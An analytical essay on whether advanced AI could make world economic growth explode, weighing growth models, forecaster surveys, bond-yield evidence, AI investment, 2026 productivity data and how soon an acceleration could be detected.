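| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | Software and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages grow faster | Growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

Even the two positive signs implied that a singularity was far off. Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which in his simulation happens when capital receives about 80% of income. At the rate of increase since 2000, capital's share of income in the United States would reach that level around 2100. Information technology's share of capital would take more than another century to reach that level. Nordhaus was not sure why capital's share of income had been rising, and noted that housing or measurement errors might explain part of the rise.

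He considered whether official statistics missed an acceleration because they left out free services such as internet search. He roughly estimated that counting the time people spend on these services would have added only 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth since 1995.

The published version of the paper, Nordhaus (2021), reached the same conclusion, but Davidson points out that the data stop around 2014, so the results describe the economy before large language models. Nordhaus wanted the tests to be updated over time, which is straightforward because they use regular US government statistics.

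It is less clear how much warning these figures could give. A gradual takeover by information technology would show up in prices and income shares for decades. But if AI suddenly became able to do jobs that earlier computers could not, the past ease of substitution would be a poor guide, and the figures would change only after firms had started using AI widely. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 because of Nordhaus's results, but hardly changed it for the second half of the century.

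### What the long curve still adds

Christiano based his argument on the output curve and mentioned AI only briefly. In these models, AI causes nearly all the acceleration, and the date of any acceleration depends on when capable machines arrive and what they cost. We can't infer either from the output curve. Roodman's median date of 2047 comes from a b of 0.55, estimated from past data, but a feedback loop that runs through machines could have a quite different b and starting growth rate.

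History is still useful as evidence about the mechanism. Modern data cannot show what happens when more output leads to more workers, because it hasn't done so in rich countries since the nineteenth century. The only record of the full loop, in which those workers also produce more ideas and so more output, comes from premodern economies, whose figures are the least reliable. If Garfinkel is right that there was no long acceleration, economists would lose their main historical test of the idea that more workers and more ideas reinforce each other. They would still have the simpler argument that an economy can grow much faster if it can build its workers, even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu say they would still find the basic case persuasive if their account of economic history proved wrong.

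The curve also provides a prior, a starting estimate of how likely large accelerations are before considering AI. Davidson uses it against people who dismiss 30% growth because no country has come close. But history also supports a prior against acceleration. Electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers all transformed daily life, while output per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year. Someone who sees AI as another such technology should expect about 2% again. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of those inventions turned labour into something people could manufacture. Which prior to use therefore depends on whether AI will do that, and we can't tell from the historical record.

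Even without the curve, growth theory supports Christiano's claim that assuming more of the same is also speculative. Davidson found that economists have had great difficulty explaining why growth should stay constant. In most of their models, it does so only if some quantity has exactly the right value. In one, doubling the machinery per worker must make each worker exactly twice as productive. If the effect is slightly smaller, growth fades to zero, and if it is slightly larger, output becomes infinite. The economist Robert Solow remarked that you would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect that kind of luck.

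Davidson is most convinced by Jones's explanation that steady growth came from a steadily growing population. This makes the past century of constant growth look temporary, but it gives no reason to expect acceleration. Davidson thinks growth will most likely slow over the rest of the century unless AI learns to replace human workers.

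## What do economists, forecasters and investors expect?

Christiano used "smart money" as a figure of speech. Since then, economists and trained forecasters have estimated economic growth under advanced AI, and bond and share prices give some indication of what investors expect.

### What economists forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI companies and AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents forecast average annual growth in inflation-adjusted US output for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, first overall and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

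In the rapid case, AI systems outperform people at most mental and physical tasks, at no greater cost, and shorten years of research to months or days. On average, the economists gave this case a 14% chance.

| Group | Overall median, 2045–2049 | Median if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
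| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Every group's overall median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.4% or 2.5%, close to the current rate. The economists put the chance of growth averaging above 10% in 2045–2049 at just under 1% overall and about 5% in the rapid case. The AI specialists put it at about 1.4% overall and 10% in the rapid case.

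These forecasts are far below what growth models predict when machines can do all production and research. Part of the gap may come from the scenario, since AI that outperforms people at "most" tasks could still leave some weak links. The economists' most common reason for modest forecasts was delay. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Delay explains a low forecast for 2030 better than one for the late 2040s, when the technology would be more than fifteen years old.

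According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Lack of precedent is weak evidence on its own, since growth during the Industrial Revolution was unprecedented too. Other economists cited ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

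Critics of such surveys often object that experts underestimate how fast AI improves, in which case the 14% chance given to rapid progress is too low. Even if the economists were certain of rapid progress, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise only from 2.5% to 3.5%, and their chance of growth above 10% only from about 1% to 5%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less about how soon it will arrive, so better AI systems alone won't settle the disagreement.

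The sample is small because only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the team contacted finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those the team contacted, though reweighting their answers made little difference. Nearly all of them study AI, growth or technological change, so unfamiliarity with the subject probably doesn't explain their caution.

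Earlier surveys are less informative about growth. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047, but this forecast concerns AI's abilities rather than its effect on output. In another survey, leading economists mostly agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

### Forecasting platforms

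Forecasting websites have asked more directly about explosive growth. By August 2026, 52 people on Metaculus, which combines forecasts from volunteers, had answered *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be*, which covers the fastest year of growth this century. Their median was 11.3%, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 7.2% to 28.9%. That implies about a one-in-four chance of growth near 30% or higher in at least one year, close to Davidson's estimate of about a 30% chance of explosive growth by 2100.

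A single best year is an easier target than a five-year average, and a rebound after a disaster would also count. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* was 4.4%, from 36 forecasters. This is above the recent rate of about 3%, but the middle half of the distribution ran from 2.9% to 6.0%.

Forecasters have also been asked what would follow human-level AI. In *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, Barnett asked how likely a year of 30% growth would be within 15 years of its arrival. As of October 2024, 165 forecasters put the chance at 57%. That is hard to reconcile with a one-in-four chance for the whole century unless forecasters also think human-level AI will probably not arrive in time. In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), the median forecast as of January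 2025 was a gap of about four years between AGI and the first year of 25% growth.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, were bolder. In July 2025, they put the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043 at 45%. Two months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by 2035 at 25%. Both markets used play money and had very little trading, so Metaculus deserves more weight. But its forecasters on growth are also few, and they choose which questions to answer. People who expect AI to transform the economy may be more likely to answer questions about explosive growth.

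### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

Bond investors have much more at stake. Anyone who lends money gives up spending now in exchange for spending later. The richer people expect to be, the less they need extra money later, and the more interest they want before they will lend. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate ≈ ρ + θ × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ is impatience, including the yearly chance of not living to enjoy the money. The number θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If θ is 1, someone who consumes 1% more values an extra dollar about 1% less.

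Suppose θ is 1 and ρ is 1%. A person who consumes 100 this year and expects to consume 102 next year wants about 3% interest, 2% for growth and 1% for impatience. If they expected to consume 130 instead, they would want about 31%. With a θ of 2, the two rates would be about 5% and 70%.

Expecting a catastrophe would also raise real interest rates. If people thought there was a 5% chance each year that AI would kill everyone, they would want about 5 percentage points more interest on their savings, because they might not live to spend the money. High real rates could therefore reflect expectations of either rapid growth or catastrophe.

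In a 2023 essay that later became an academic paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used real interest rates to test whether investors expected AI to transform the economy or destroy humanity. Either prospect should make long-term rates high, but 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They argued that either such AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

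The test relies on interest rates rising with expected growth. Chow and his co-authors compared countries and found that medium-term real rates were higher where people expected faster growth, and where growth later turned out faster. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship. The economics writer Matthew Klein notes that real rates also rose during the American productivity boom of the 1990s.

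In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the US 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He would expect a much higher rate if investors were confident of 30% growth within a few decades. He added that using interest rates to gauge investors' expectations could not easily detect an expected rise in growth to 5%. Halperin thinks very fast growth is possible in the long run, perhaps in twenty years or more.

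### How much does a low yield rule out?

A low yield rules out fewer expectations about future growth than it seems to. For the same person, with θ at 1 and ρ at 1%, a bond that pays 100 in thirty years is worth about 41 today if consumption grows by 2% a year throughout. If growth jumps to 30% a year after twenty years, the bond is worth less than 4, because people will then be so rich that 100 means little to them.

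If there is a 10% chance of that jump, the bond's value is the weighted average of the two cases, or about 37, so its yield rises only from 3.0% to 3.3%. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities and for an earlier start.

| Chance of 30% growth | 30-year yield if it starts in 10 years | If it starts in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
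| 50% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 21% | 12% |

A yield of 2.75% is therefore good evidence that investors don't see a 50% chance of explosive growth in the next twenty years, but it is very little evidence against their seeing a 10% chance. A 10% chance would raise real rates by only 0.3 or 0.4 points, which would be hard to see because real rates move by more than that for other reasons.

The natural rate of interest is the short-term real rate that remains once temporary disturbances have passed. Many estimates of it for the United States have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) takes today's high long-term yields as a sign that investors expect AI to raise growth. Christensen and Rudebusch tested that idea in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (2026) by adding up all changes in the natural rate during three-day windows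 around AI news. Each of their four estimates fell, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government borrowing accounted for only about a fifth of the overall rise, and the rest remains unexplained.

Short windows will miss anything that investors learn gradually, such as how much companies are spending on AI. Still, if good news about AI were pushing up rates, we would not expect rates to fall when that news arrives.

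### Why do yields fall on AI news?

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on this. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Average yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. An earlier version, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, found the same pattern.

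To see whether chance could explain the falls, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days either side of each release, the result was significant at the 4% level after a correction for testing many bonds. With 30 days either side, the level was 13%, so chance is a reasonable explanation there. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time, gave weaker results of 8% and 15%.

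They also checked whether each release was good or bad news about AI progress, using Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases that looked like good news. Under the Ramsey rule, good news about growth should have raised yields.

The simplest model implies that an average release either lowered investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or lowered the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points less expected annual growth, or about 3 points less chance of an extreme outcome each year. Neither change is plausible unless other news had large effects in the opposite direction, so something else probably explains at least part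 of the fall.

One possibility is uncertainty. Suppose the person from the earlier example is equally likely to consume 90 or 114 next year. The average is still 102, but the fear of having only 90 makes saving more attractive, so the interest rate they want drops from 3% to about 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this effect in their data, but PIMCO, a large bond investor, cites such saving in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* as one reason AI could lower rates for some years.

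Another possibility is that the gains from AI go to a few people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human work and raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Shareholders may become much richer, while the households that buy safe bonds expect to consume less and so save more. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

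Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developers control, but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This could fit the explanation above, since open-weight models might spread the gains more widely, though the two groups of releases also differ in other ways.

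Kung and Paron offer a third explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, arguing that lower yields need not mean lower growth expectations. If AI speeds up growth, tax revenue may rise and make government bonds safer, so investors will accept less interest on them.

The economist Scott Sumner finds the models in which AI lowers interest rates unconvincing because of their assumptions about who receives the income. The interest-rate test depends mainly on how that income is distributed. If most people share in the growth, low real yields are evidence against an imminent growth explosion. If the gains go mostly to people who own stocks, yields could stay low even when investors expect very fast growth.

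Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The Ramsey rule assumes that extra money matters less to people as they get richer. But if growth brings valuable new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may want to save for them. DeLong tried to deal with the same difficulty by allowing for new kinds of goods.

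### What the spending on data centres implies

Companies are investing heavily in AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. This spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is $755 billion. The worldwide total equaled 0.6% of US output in 2022 and would equal 2.4% in 2026, well above the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s.

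In their model, a company keeps investing until the last dollar is only just expected to pay for itself. The spending they project through 2027 is justified only if productivity in the AI sector reaches about 2.7 times its old level. That alone would add 5 percentage points to total output growth by 2030, or a little over 1 point a year.

Their more dramatic scenarios have extra growth of up to 58 points by 2030. These assume a 50% chance, in each of two years, of another productivity jump of the same size. They chose 50% to represent extreme uncertainty and to match the wide range of industry forecasts, so the 58-point figure partly reflects AI companies' own predictions. The 5-point figure has a firmer basis, but it still assumes that managers have judged the returns correctly. Companies may also overspend for fear of falling behind their rivals.

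Wachter and Wachter's model gives expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk. But the interest rate on safe loans rises by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty makes people save more. This makes it hard to infer growth expectations from bond yields, since a rise of that size is smaller than the unexplained rise in the natural rate of interest since 2020.

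High share prices are weaker evidence of faster world growth. Suppose AI companies came to earn $2 trillion a year in profit, enough to justify a combined value of $40 trillion at twenty times earnings. That profit would be less than 2% of 2024 world output, which was about $110 trillion at market exchange rates. Even if all of it were new output, reaching that level over ten years would add less than 0.2 percentage points to annual world growth. Much of it could instead come from rival companies' profits or from wages that firms no longer pay.

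Growth could also explode without making shares much more valuable. Competition could pass most of the gains on to customers, and higher interest rates would make distant profits worth less today. Fear of extinction would push share prices down but interest rates up, which is why Halperin prefers to look at bonds.

### Can investors see decades ahead?

Even if bond yields measure investors' expectations correctly, those expectations could be wrong. Few traders can wait thirty years to be proved right. Someone who correctly bets on explosive growth would also collect the winnings when everyone is already rich, and someone who bets on extinction would never collect.

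But a trader doesn't have to wait for the explosion to profit. If other investors came to the same view and the 30-year real yield rose from 3% to 5%, the price of a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years would fall by about 44%, and anyone who had bet against the bond would gain at once. So investors have reason to take long-range forecasts of AI seriously, provided they expect others to change their minds soon enough.

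Share prices fell in February 2026 after the research firm Citrini published an essay imagining AI replacing office workers and destroying demand by 2028, though the essay may not have caused the fall. In his Mercatus Center interview, Halperin took this as a sign of how far ahead investors look. He also found the essay's economics unconvincing, so if it did move prices, investors were looking far ahead but reacting to a poor argument.

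### Over what horizon?

Christiano's range of 20 to 80 years, counted from about 2017, runs from the late 2030s to the late 2090s. The economists' survey stops at 2049 and 30-year bonds at the mid-2050s, so they cover no more than about the first third of that period. Until about 2050, most economists expect steady US growth, or slightly faster growth if AI advances rapidly. Their forecasts are higher than the two long-run projections that Karger and colleagues use for comparison, which are 1.3% and 1.6% for US growth in the late 2040s. Bond yields are evidence against confidently expecting explosive growth by the mid-2040s, but not against a small chance of it. Spending on data centres suggests that managers expect AI to become a much larger industry, which could happen with only a modest rise in world growth.

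Thirty-year bonds can't show what investors expect after the mid-2050s, and forecasts for that period conflict. Most of the specialists Rennert and colleagues interviewed expected growth in rich countries to slow. Volunteer forecasters on Metaculus give about even odds that the world economy will grow by more than 11% in at least one year before 2100.

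## Has growth begun to speed up by late 2026?

Growth in world output has not yet sped up. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that world output, measured at PPP, grew 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). At those rates, output doubles in 20 to 23 years. None of these rates exceeds the 2000–2019 average.

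Growth has dipped in 2026 because the US-Israeli war with Iran has pushed oil above $100 a barrel, though spending on AI has helped the countries that build data centres or supply their chips. In its October report, quoted in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the IMF describes the world economy as "not simply slowing or accelerating". It finds that growth is shifting between countries, and that 32 countries now produce 95% of it, compared with 54 in April.

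These estimates also move a good deal after the event.

| IMF estimate published in | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3.2% | 3.1% | |
| January 2026 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| July 2026 | | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| October 2026 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

The first row comes from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* and the second from its *World Economic Outlook Update, January 2026*. The estimate of growth in 2025 rose by 0.3 points within a year, so year-to-year differences of that size mean little.

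### Christiano's schedule so far

Christiano's illustrative schedule has output doubling between 2025 and 2035, which requires growth to average 7.2% a year. If growth stays at 3% until 2030, it would have to average about 11.5% from then until 2035, faster than China's average during its four-decade boom.

Growth that averages 7.2% over ten years could start lower and rise. If doubling times keep halving smoothly (a b of 1), output is inversely proportional to the number of years left before the singularity, so a ten-year doubling begins 20 years before it. Growth would then be 5.3% in 2026 and 5.6% in 2027, and output in 2030 would be a third higher than in 2025. The IMF's growth forecasts are more than two percentage points lower in both years. If growth matched those forecasts and was 3% a year after that, output in 2030 would be only 16% higher than in 2025.

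So the version in which the acceleration starts in 2025 already fits the data poorly. But Christiano gave no firm start date, and we would expect ordinary growth in 2026 if the acceleration starts in 2045 or 2075.

### American productivity

If technology is speeding up growth, the effect should appear first in the richest countries, and most clearly in labour productivity, or output per hour of work. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the latest figures for American businesses outside farming.

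| Period | Productivity growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% |

Productivity has therefore grown faster since 2019 than before. But the faster period began three years before ChatGPT's release, and growth in the latest year was no faster than the average since 2019. The 3.6% is an annualised rate, so productivity rose by about 0.9% in three months. Quarterly figures are volatile, and the statisticians had just revised second-quarter growth from 1.4% to 2.1%.

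Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that the government raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, the fastest rate in three years. The economy had grown at a 2.2% rate in the quarter before, and a similar burst in 2023 did not last.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the US Federal Reserve judge that AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity growth so far, and that the pickup since 2019 probably has older causes. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which would explain the small effect.

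Even if AI caused the whole rise from 1.5% to 2.2% in the United States, it would add only about 0.1 percentage points to world growth, because the country produces about 15% of world output at PPP. Other rich economies show no sign of an acceleration. The IMF expects the euro area to grow by 1.1% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027.

The new figures also update three of Nordhaus's tests. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which fits an economy shifting towards machines. Productivity growth has improved slightly since he wrote. But after inflation, hourly pay rose by only 1.0% over the year, whereas in his model wages soar as a singularity approaches. None of the three measures is close to the levels he associated with a singularity.

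### What building data centres adds

AI affects the economy in two ways. Spending on data centres raises demand straight away, and the AI that runs in them may later let people produce more. Only the second effect can keep growth accelerating, because building a data centre adds to output once, and companies must increase their spending again to add the same amount to growth the next year.

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates the first channel in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. He puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of American GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 percentage point of that excess went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output instead.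 In his simulation, the buildout has made the US economy 0.3% larger than it would otherwise have been. Adding the effect of higher share prices, which encouraged wealthy households to spend, brings the total to 0.6%.

Since the extra spending began in mid-2024, these effects amount to 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Capital Economics, a consultancy cited in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026), estimates that AI investment contributes about 0.3 points in 2025 and a similar amount in 2026. The effect could be smaller in Furman's model, because the central bank raises interest rates when demand is strong, which discourages other investment, such as housing. American private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

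For world output, it doesn't matter which country makes the chips. The extra American spending is about $440 billion a year, or 0.4% of world output at market exchange rates. Spread over the roughly two years since it began, it added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to world growth, even if it displaced no other spending.

Inflation also helps show which channel dominates. Prices tend to ease when people can suddenly produce more and rise when they only want to buy more. US consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October 2026, and by 3.3% without food and energy, the most in almost three years. Oil and tariffs explain some of this, but the pattern looks more like strong demand than a surge in productivity. Furman thinks the data also show a small productivity gain from AI, though he calls the signs debatable and leaves them out of his simulation.

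The boost from construction could reverse. Technology shares fell sharply in November 2026. If the building boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, Furman's model predicts that American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Such a bust would be weak evidence on whether AI can eventually speed up growth. The internet, for example, kept spreading after the telecommunications crash around 2000.

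### Are the gains late, hidden or absent?

There is good reason to expect a delay, because a firm that buys an AI system still has to change how its staff work, and the statistics mostly count the effort of doing so as a cost. Suppose a firm with 100 equally productive employees assigns ten of them to redesign its work for a year. Its output and measured productivity both fall by 10%. If the redesign then raises output to 15% above the original level, measured productivity jumps by 28% in the following year. The statistics understate productivity growth during the redesign and overstate it afterwards, so a period of heavy reorganisation could look like stagnation.

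Other gains may never appear in GDP. It leaves out the time people save when a free chatbot answers a question, and statisticians struggle to measure quality. If AI helps a doctor make better diagnoses in the same number of appointments, recorded output may not change.

But unmeasured gains can't reconcile the 2025 schedule with the statistics. If true world growth were 7.2% while the statistics showed 3%, they would be missing about $4.6 trillion of new output every year, roughly as much as Germany produces. The acceleration in the growth models also requires output that people can reinvest in more machines, and that many new chip factories and power stations would be impossible to hide. An unmeasured improvement in medical advice might help patients a great deal without providing any output to reinvest.

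Telling whether the gains from AI are late or absent requires comparing firms and industries. If the gains are only late, they should appear first where people use AI most, grow with the number of years since adoption, and spread as other firms reorganise. Several years of intensive use with no difference between heavy and light users would be evidence that the gains are absent. The national figures for 2026 can't settle the question because most firms don't yet use AI intensively. If adoption continues at its present speed, low use will be a much weaker explanation for missing gains by 2030.

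### Is AI speeding up research?

In the growth models, the acceleration depends above all on machines doing research, and this may be visible in AI laboratories long before it affects GDP. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, start from estimates by Chan and co-authors of how strongly better AI software would speed up the development of still better software. The equation is a version of the one used earlier for ideas:

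dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour helps. If AI did all the research, E would rise in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^(λ − β). The central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The difference, 0.39, corresponds to b, so each doubling of software quality would raise its growth rate by 31%.

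The estimates are too uncertain to show whether such a loop would run away, which requires λ/β to be above 1. Li and colleagues cite one estimate with a 90% range from 0.73 to 2.09. With β at 1.01, each doubling would slow progress by 17% at the bottom of that range and more than double its pace at the top. Li and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the logarithm of the ratio and get a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1, but they warn that this doesn't validate the range itself. The calculation also assumes complete automation, whereas people still direct the research.

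According to OpenAI's own measurements of how much its researchers use AI, in mid-August 2026 its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human staff. Running time measures how much work the agents attempted rather than how much they achieved. If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, OpenAI's research labour would have quadrupled, and with a λ of 1.40 its progress would be about seven times faster. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their work in June, describe AI models as improving steadily, and faster by some measures, which is far short of a sevenfold jump. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that more computing power accounts for some of the extra activity, and that human steering and other bottlenecks still matter.

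Mathematics provides more direct evidence that AI can produce new results. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Three were withdrawn a day later after someone found a sign error. This is a striking change, but mathematics needs no laboratory, clinical trial or factory, so progress there could be much faster than in fields that affect output more directly. The number of manuscripts is also a poor measure of their importance.

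A stronger test would compare the laboratories' progress with their inputs. They have been adding computing power and staff as well as agents, and any of these could speed up their work. If progress kept accelerating while computing power and human effort grew no faster than before, that would be evidence of a feedback loop.

### How soon could anyone tell?

World growth varies from year to year, so a good year proves little. Suppose that a typical year lands about 1.5 percentage points above or below the long-run average, a round number chosen for this example. If the ups and downs of different years are independent, the average of n years is off by about 1.5/√n points. To be fairly confident that growth has risen above 3%, we would want the average to exceed 3% by twice that amount. The number of years needed is then

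n = (3 / rise in growth)²

| Growth rises from 3% to | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 36 |
| 4% | 9 |
| 5% | 3 |
| 7.2% | 1 |

A jump to explosive growth would be obvious within a year, but a rise of half a percentage point could go unconfirmed for a generation. It would take about two years to confirm or reject the smooth version of Christiano's schedule. If the IMF is right about 2026 and 2027, average growth in those years will fall short of the schedule by about twice the typical error. The war makes that shortfall slightly weaker evidence against the schedule, because it can lower growth regardless of the trend.

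A gradual restart would be much harder to detect. If growth began at 3% and accelerated with Roodman's b of 0.55, it would reach only 3.6% after ten years and 4.5% after twenty. Confirming the acceleration by the same standard would take nearly two decades, leaving about 40 years before the model's singularity.

The ups and downs in growth aren't independent. World output grew by around 6% in 2021 because it had shrunk during the pandemic the year before, so a forecaster should ignore rebounds and look for growth well above the old trend. Revisions to the data add another delay of about a year.

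Li and colleagues study detection in a cleaner setting. Their model contains ideas, not GDP. Each idea improves AI software by a fixed percentage, and an observer who sees every idea arrive has to decide whether ideas are arriving at a constant rate or ever faster. If the observer accepts a 5% chance of error either way, the number of ideas needed is roughly

3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each idea. The formula works best when ℓ is small.

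If b is 0.39 and each idea improves the software by 1%, the formula gives about 130 ideas. By then the software is 3.6 times better, and about 60% of the expected time to the explosion remains. If each idea instead doubles the software's quality, the formula gives about eight ideas, and after nine only 9% of the expected time remains. Many small steps therefore give much more warning than a few large ones.

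Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the observer knows the original rate of progress and how strong the acceleration would be. Without a minimum strength to look for, no fixed amount of data can rule out an acceleration, because it could still be too slow to detect. Christiano's "eventually" has the same problem, and the only remedy is to agree on particular observations in advance.

### What to watch until 2030

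The thresholds below are rough, but most of the evidence should be available by 2030.

| Observation | Raises the odds of an acceleration | Lowers them |
|---|---|---|
| World growth | Above 5% for three years, with no recession just before | About 3% throughout, despite cheap oil and no major crisis |
| American productivity | Above 3% a year for several years while inflation falls | Back to about 1.5% |
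| Firms that use AI heavily | Pull further ahead each year | Do no better than others after years of use |
| AI research | Accelerates without faster growth in computing power or staff | Slows even as agents do more of the work |
| Range of automated work | Extends to laboratories, construction and factories | Stays mostly in software and office work |
| Spending on AI | Customers' payments cover its cost | Companies cut back because revenue falls short |

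The last row may be settled first. Capital Economics calculates that if investment continues at today's level, the major AI companies will need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s, which it considers very unlikely. A cutback in investment would mainly delay an acceleration by making computing power scarcer. The second-to-last row matters more for world output, because robots and automated laboratories would remove weak links that better software alone cannot.

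Slow growth until 2030 should change our minds less than fast growth would. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that an acceleration starts in 2025, in 2045, in 2075 or never. Five more years of ordinary growth would rule out a 2025 start and raise the chance of "never" from 25% to 33%. But three years of growth above 5% without a preceding slump would be very surprising unless an acceleration had begun, since the world has not had such a run since the early 1970s.
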